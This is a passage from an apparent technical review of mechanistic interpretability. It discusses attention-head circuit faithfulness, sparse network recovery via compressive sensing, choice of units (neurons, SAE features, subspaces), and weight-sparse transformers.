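The model has 1,152 heads. The faithfulness test kept the selected heads at the final position and replaced the output of every other head there with its output on another prompt. Earlier positions ran normally, so the test covers only how the model reads the stored labels. The table gives the resulting difference in nats for labels that are common programming placeholders, such as "foo", and for rare invented words.

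| Heads kept | Placeholder labels | Rare-word labels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| None | -0.14 | 0.19 |
| 79 selected | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| About 79 random | -0.10 | 0.16 |
| 189 selected | 1.44 | 2.40 |

Gao and Gao describe the 79 heads as keeping about 60 per cent of the margin, but in these figures the share is 59 per cent for rare words and 49 per cent for placeholders. The 189 heads produce at least twice the full model's margin, because the heads left out oppose the right label on balance. With meaningful labels such as "animal" and "food", the 189 heads come close to the full model, losing only 0.16 of the 2.87 nats that come from following the examples.

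The researchers got the larger set by testing prompts with meaningful labels, where they found 110 more heads that affected the answer. They found most of these by screening heads one at a time against a cutoff of 0.03 nats. With arbitrary labels, the same heads attend to similar positions but barely affect the answer. The size of the circuit therefore depends on the labels and the cutoff, much as the size of the best set in the noisy example depends on the penalty.

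The effects of individual heads are small, but they add up. Removing the most important reader lowered the difference by 0.09 nats and removing 20 readers lowered it by 0.74, while removing 20 random heads changed it by 0.02. In Llama 3.2 3B, 271 of the 288 heads tested individually changed the difference by 0.03 nats or less, but removing the 24 ranked as the strongest brakes raised it by 1.90, compared with 0.12 for random heads. Ranking heads by their separate effects found both groups, so they behave more like an ADDER gate than an OR gate, but the ranking gives no clear cutoff for how many heads to include.

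Gao and Gao attribute the large groups of heads to a limit on how much each head can contribute. A head can change the answer by at most the product of its attention to the labels, the size of what it writes, and how strongly the final layer responds to it. No head in Qwen3 4B directly added more than 0.2 nats, so an answer of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. When the researchers switched the class of the final sentence, 14 heads supplied half of the change and 46 supplied 80 per cent. The limit explains why one head is not enough, but not why the model uses dozens.

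If the reader heads were copies limited only by the size of their output, amplifying a few should make up for removing the rest. Removing 17 of the 20 caused a loss of 0.89 nats with rare-word labels and 0.50 with placeholders. Multiplying the outputs of the remaining three by four reduced these losses to 0.46 and 0.44, and multiplying by eight made them worse. Gao and Gao conclude that the other heads carry information that the three lack.

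The rare-word result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If the heads were copies of one another, three at four times their strength would do the work of 12, nine more than at normal strength, and so recover only 53 per cent of the loss from removing 17. They recovered 48 per cent. With placeholders they recovered just 12 per cent, which does suggest that the heads differ. The failure at eight times their strength could also come from activations far outside the range that later layers normally receive.

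Gao and Gao report populations instead of a minimal set. A population is a group of heads, described by the directions the group reads and writes. They use populations only where an effect is spread across many heads, which is not the case for the final sentence's class, where two heads account for 40 per cent of the effect. Their results show that no single reader is necessary, but they didn't search over sets, so a set much smaller than 189 could be sufficient.

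### Recovering a sparse network from its outputs

Compressive sensing is the study of how to recover a sparse signal from few measurements. In its standard linear form, it is the same problem as sparse regression. If the entries of the data matrix are random draws from a normal distribution, about $2s\ln(p/s)$ observations are enough to identify $s$ nonzero coefficients among $p$. For example, about 92 observations are enough to find 10 nonzero coefficients among 1,000.

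Barth and von Petersenn (2025) tested whether a similar result holds for neural networks in *Probabilistic and nonlinear compressive sensing*. They trained a large student network on the outputs of a small teacher network, with a penalty on the number of nonzero parameters, and checked whether the student recovered the teacher's parameters.

Many of the linear guarantees rely on a condition called restricted isometry:

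$$\alpha\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|_2^2 \le \|\Phi(\theta_1-\theta_2)\|_2^2 \le \beta\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|_2^2$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are two sparse sets of coefficients, and $\Phi$ is the matrix that turns coefficients into predictions. The left side requires different coefficients to give clearly different predictions, and $\alpha$ sets how different. An extension to nonlinear models replaces $\Phi$ with the derivative of the output with respect to the parameters.

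Networks violate this requirement. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged. Reversing the sign of every parameter attached to a neuron also leaves it unchanged with the tanh function that Barth and von Petersenn used. A teacher network with hidden layers of five and eight neurons therefore has about 40 billion equivalent versions. Even near a single version, some changes to the parameters barely affect the output. The smallest values of the derivative matrix in their experiments were several orders of magnitude too low for the nonlinear theorem to apply.

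A similar difficulty arises with masks, even though the network's weights are known. In the noise-free example, two masks of 500 neurons that share no neurons give identical outputs, so it is impossible to tell from the outputs which mask was used.

Recovery is still possible in theory. Fefferman and Markel proved in 1993 that, under certain conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function differ only by these swaps and sign changes. With unlimited data and a perfect search, the student would therefore match the teacher apart from those differences. However, one of the conditions is that no parameter is zero, and pruning sets parameters to zero.

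In the experiment, the teacher had 72 parameters and the student had 751. Barth and von Petersenn trained the student on 300 noisy examples, using a smooth approximation of the L0 penalty. They then put every network into a standard form by reversing signs until all the biases were positive and sorting the neurons by bias, so that equivalent networks would look the same.

With a moderate penalty, the student predicted better and its function closely resembled the teacher's, but its parameters did not. At the penalties with the lowest test error, students were less sparse than the teacher, and penalties strong enough to make them as sparse also made their predictions worse. No penalty strength recovered the teacher's parameters, even up to symmetry.

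Another experiment started a student within about a millionth of the teacher's parameters and trained it on 10,000 noise-free examples. The student first moved closer to the teacher and then away from it, while its predictions kept improving. This run used no L0 penalty, so it provides evidence about gradient descent and not about sparsity. The published curves are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so they don't show how far the student moved.

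Gradient descent may have missed the true L0 minimum, so these results don't show that the minimum itself is wrong. They concern learning parameters from outputs, so they apply more directly to training a sparse substitute for a network than to selecting parts of an existing one. In either case, a sparse network that predicts well may still differ in internal structure from the network it imitates.

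### Changing the units

If a mask over neurons has to include many of them, a researcher can choose a different unit. An SAE trained on the 1,000 neurons could learn a single feature that points along $u$, and a mask over SAE features would then need to include only that feature.

This requires a second network. An SAE with 65,536 features for a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions has about 134 million weights. It also reconstructs the activations imperfectly, so a circuit of SAE features either leaves out part of the original computation or needs an extra term for the error. Choi and colleagues also found that retraining can change the features.

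The count may be smaller partly because some of the information has moved into the definition of each unit. Barth and von Petersenn treat the L0 norm as a substitute for description length, the number of bits needed to specify a model. Choosing ten neurons out of 350,208 takes about 160 bits. Specifying one arbitrary direction over 1,000 neurons takes 8,000 bits at 8 bits per weight, although L0 counts it as one unit. A dictionary of directions becomes worthwhile if many behaviours use it, because its features then need to be defined only once for all of them.

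The count may also fall only slightly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that individual neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but that adding a neuron's output vector to the activations steered a model about as well as trained methods did.

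A direction's effect may also depend on how far a researcher moves along it, which is a further problem with using directions as units. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steers a model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer toward one task but together steer toward an unrelated third. Selecting units with a mask relies on each unit having much the same role whenever it is on, which isn't true of these vectors. Hewitt trained them to behave this way on purpose, so they don't show how often directions do so in ordinary use.

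Using subspaces avoids the choice of axes, because rotating the axes doesn't change the number of dimensions. The signal in the 1,000-neuron example is one-dimensional whichever axes a researcher chooses. But a larger subspace always captures at least as much as a smaller one inside it, so researchers need to compare a result with random subspaces of the same size. Gao and Gao made this comparison for the two heads that encode the class of the final sentence. The directions that the readers use for matching accounted for 64 per cent of what those heads wrote, compared with 4 per cent for a random subspace. This is good evidence that the readers use the signal, but it doesn't show which heads a researcher could remove.

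Anthropic's interpretability team has recently put less emphasis on dividing models into components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift toward research that could help with AI safety within 18 months, and toward describing models at other levels of abstraction. Much of the reasoning concerns immediate safety needs, so the decision is only weak evidence about whether a good set of units exists.

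### Training models with few connections

A researcher can instead train a model whose own units form small circuits. Gao and colleagues trained weight-sparse transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, much like iterative hard thresholding in regression. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so the model cannot easily spread a concept over many neurons.

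One study compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted code about equally well. For each of 20 simple tasks, a mask was trained to find the smallest circuit that reached a target loss. The sparse model's circuits had, on average, about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. Removing the circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks, so the rest of the model did not make up for them.

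The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP block detects any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

Researchers also predicted an unexpected failure from a circuit for closing lists. The circuit measures how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The full model did fail on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability, so the explanation held beyond the prompts used to find the circuit.

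Some of the sixteenfold difference may come from the choice of units. The comparison counts connections to individual channels of the residual stream, and sparse training tends to align a model's concepts with those channels. Dense training does little to produce this alignment. Rotating a dense model's residual stream would change the number of edges in its circuits but not its output, so its circuits might have fewer edges if measured in other units.

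Sparse training doesn't remove all redundancy either. In a few cases, Gao and colleagues merged apparently redundant nodes by hand into one node and rescaled it. A mask cannot do this refitting, and they warn that merging nodes can hide superposition.

The main drawback of sparse models is reduced capability. For a model of fixed size, more zero weights make circuits smaller but predictions worse. A larger model improves both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) also reports that large parts of the sparse models' computation remain unexplained, and that more complicated behaviours are only partly explained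 so far.

Gao and colleagues study an existing dense model by training a sparse model alongside it. Small networks called bridges translate activations between the two models at every attention layer and MLP block. The combined system is trained to reproduce the dense model's predictions even when part of the computation runs in the sparse model. The results are preliminary. A circuit found this way belongs to the sparse model, so a researcher still has to intervene on the dense model to check that it works the same way.
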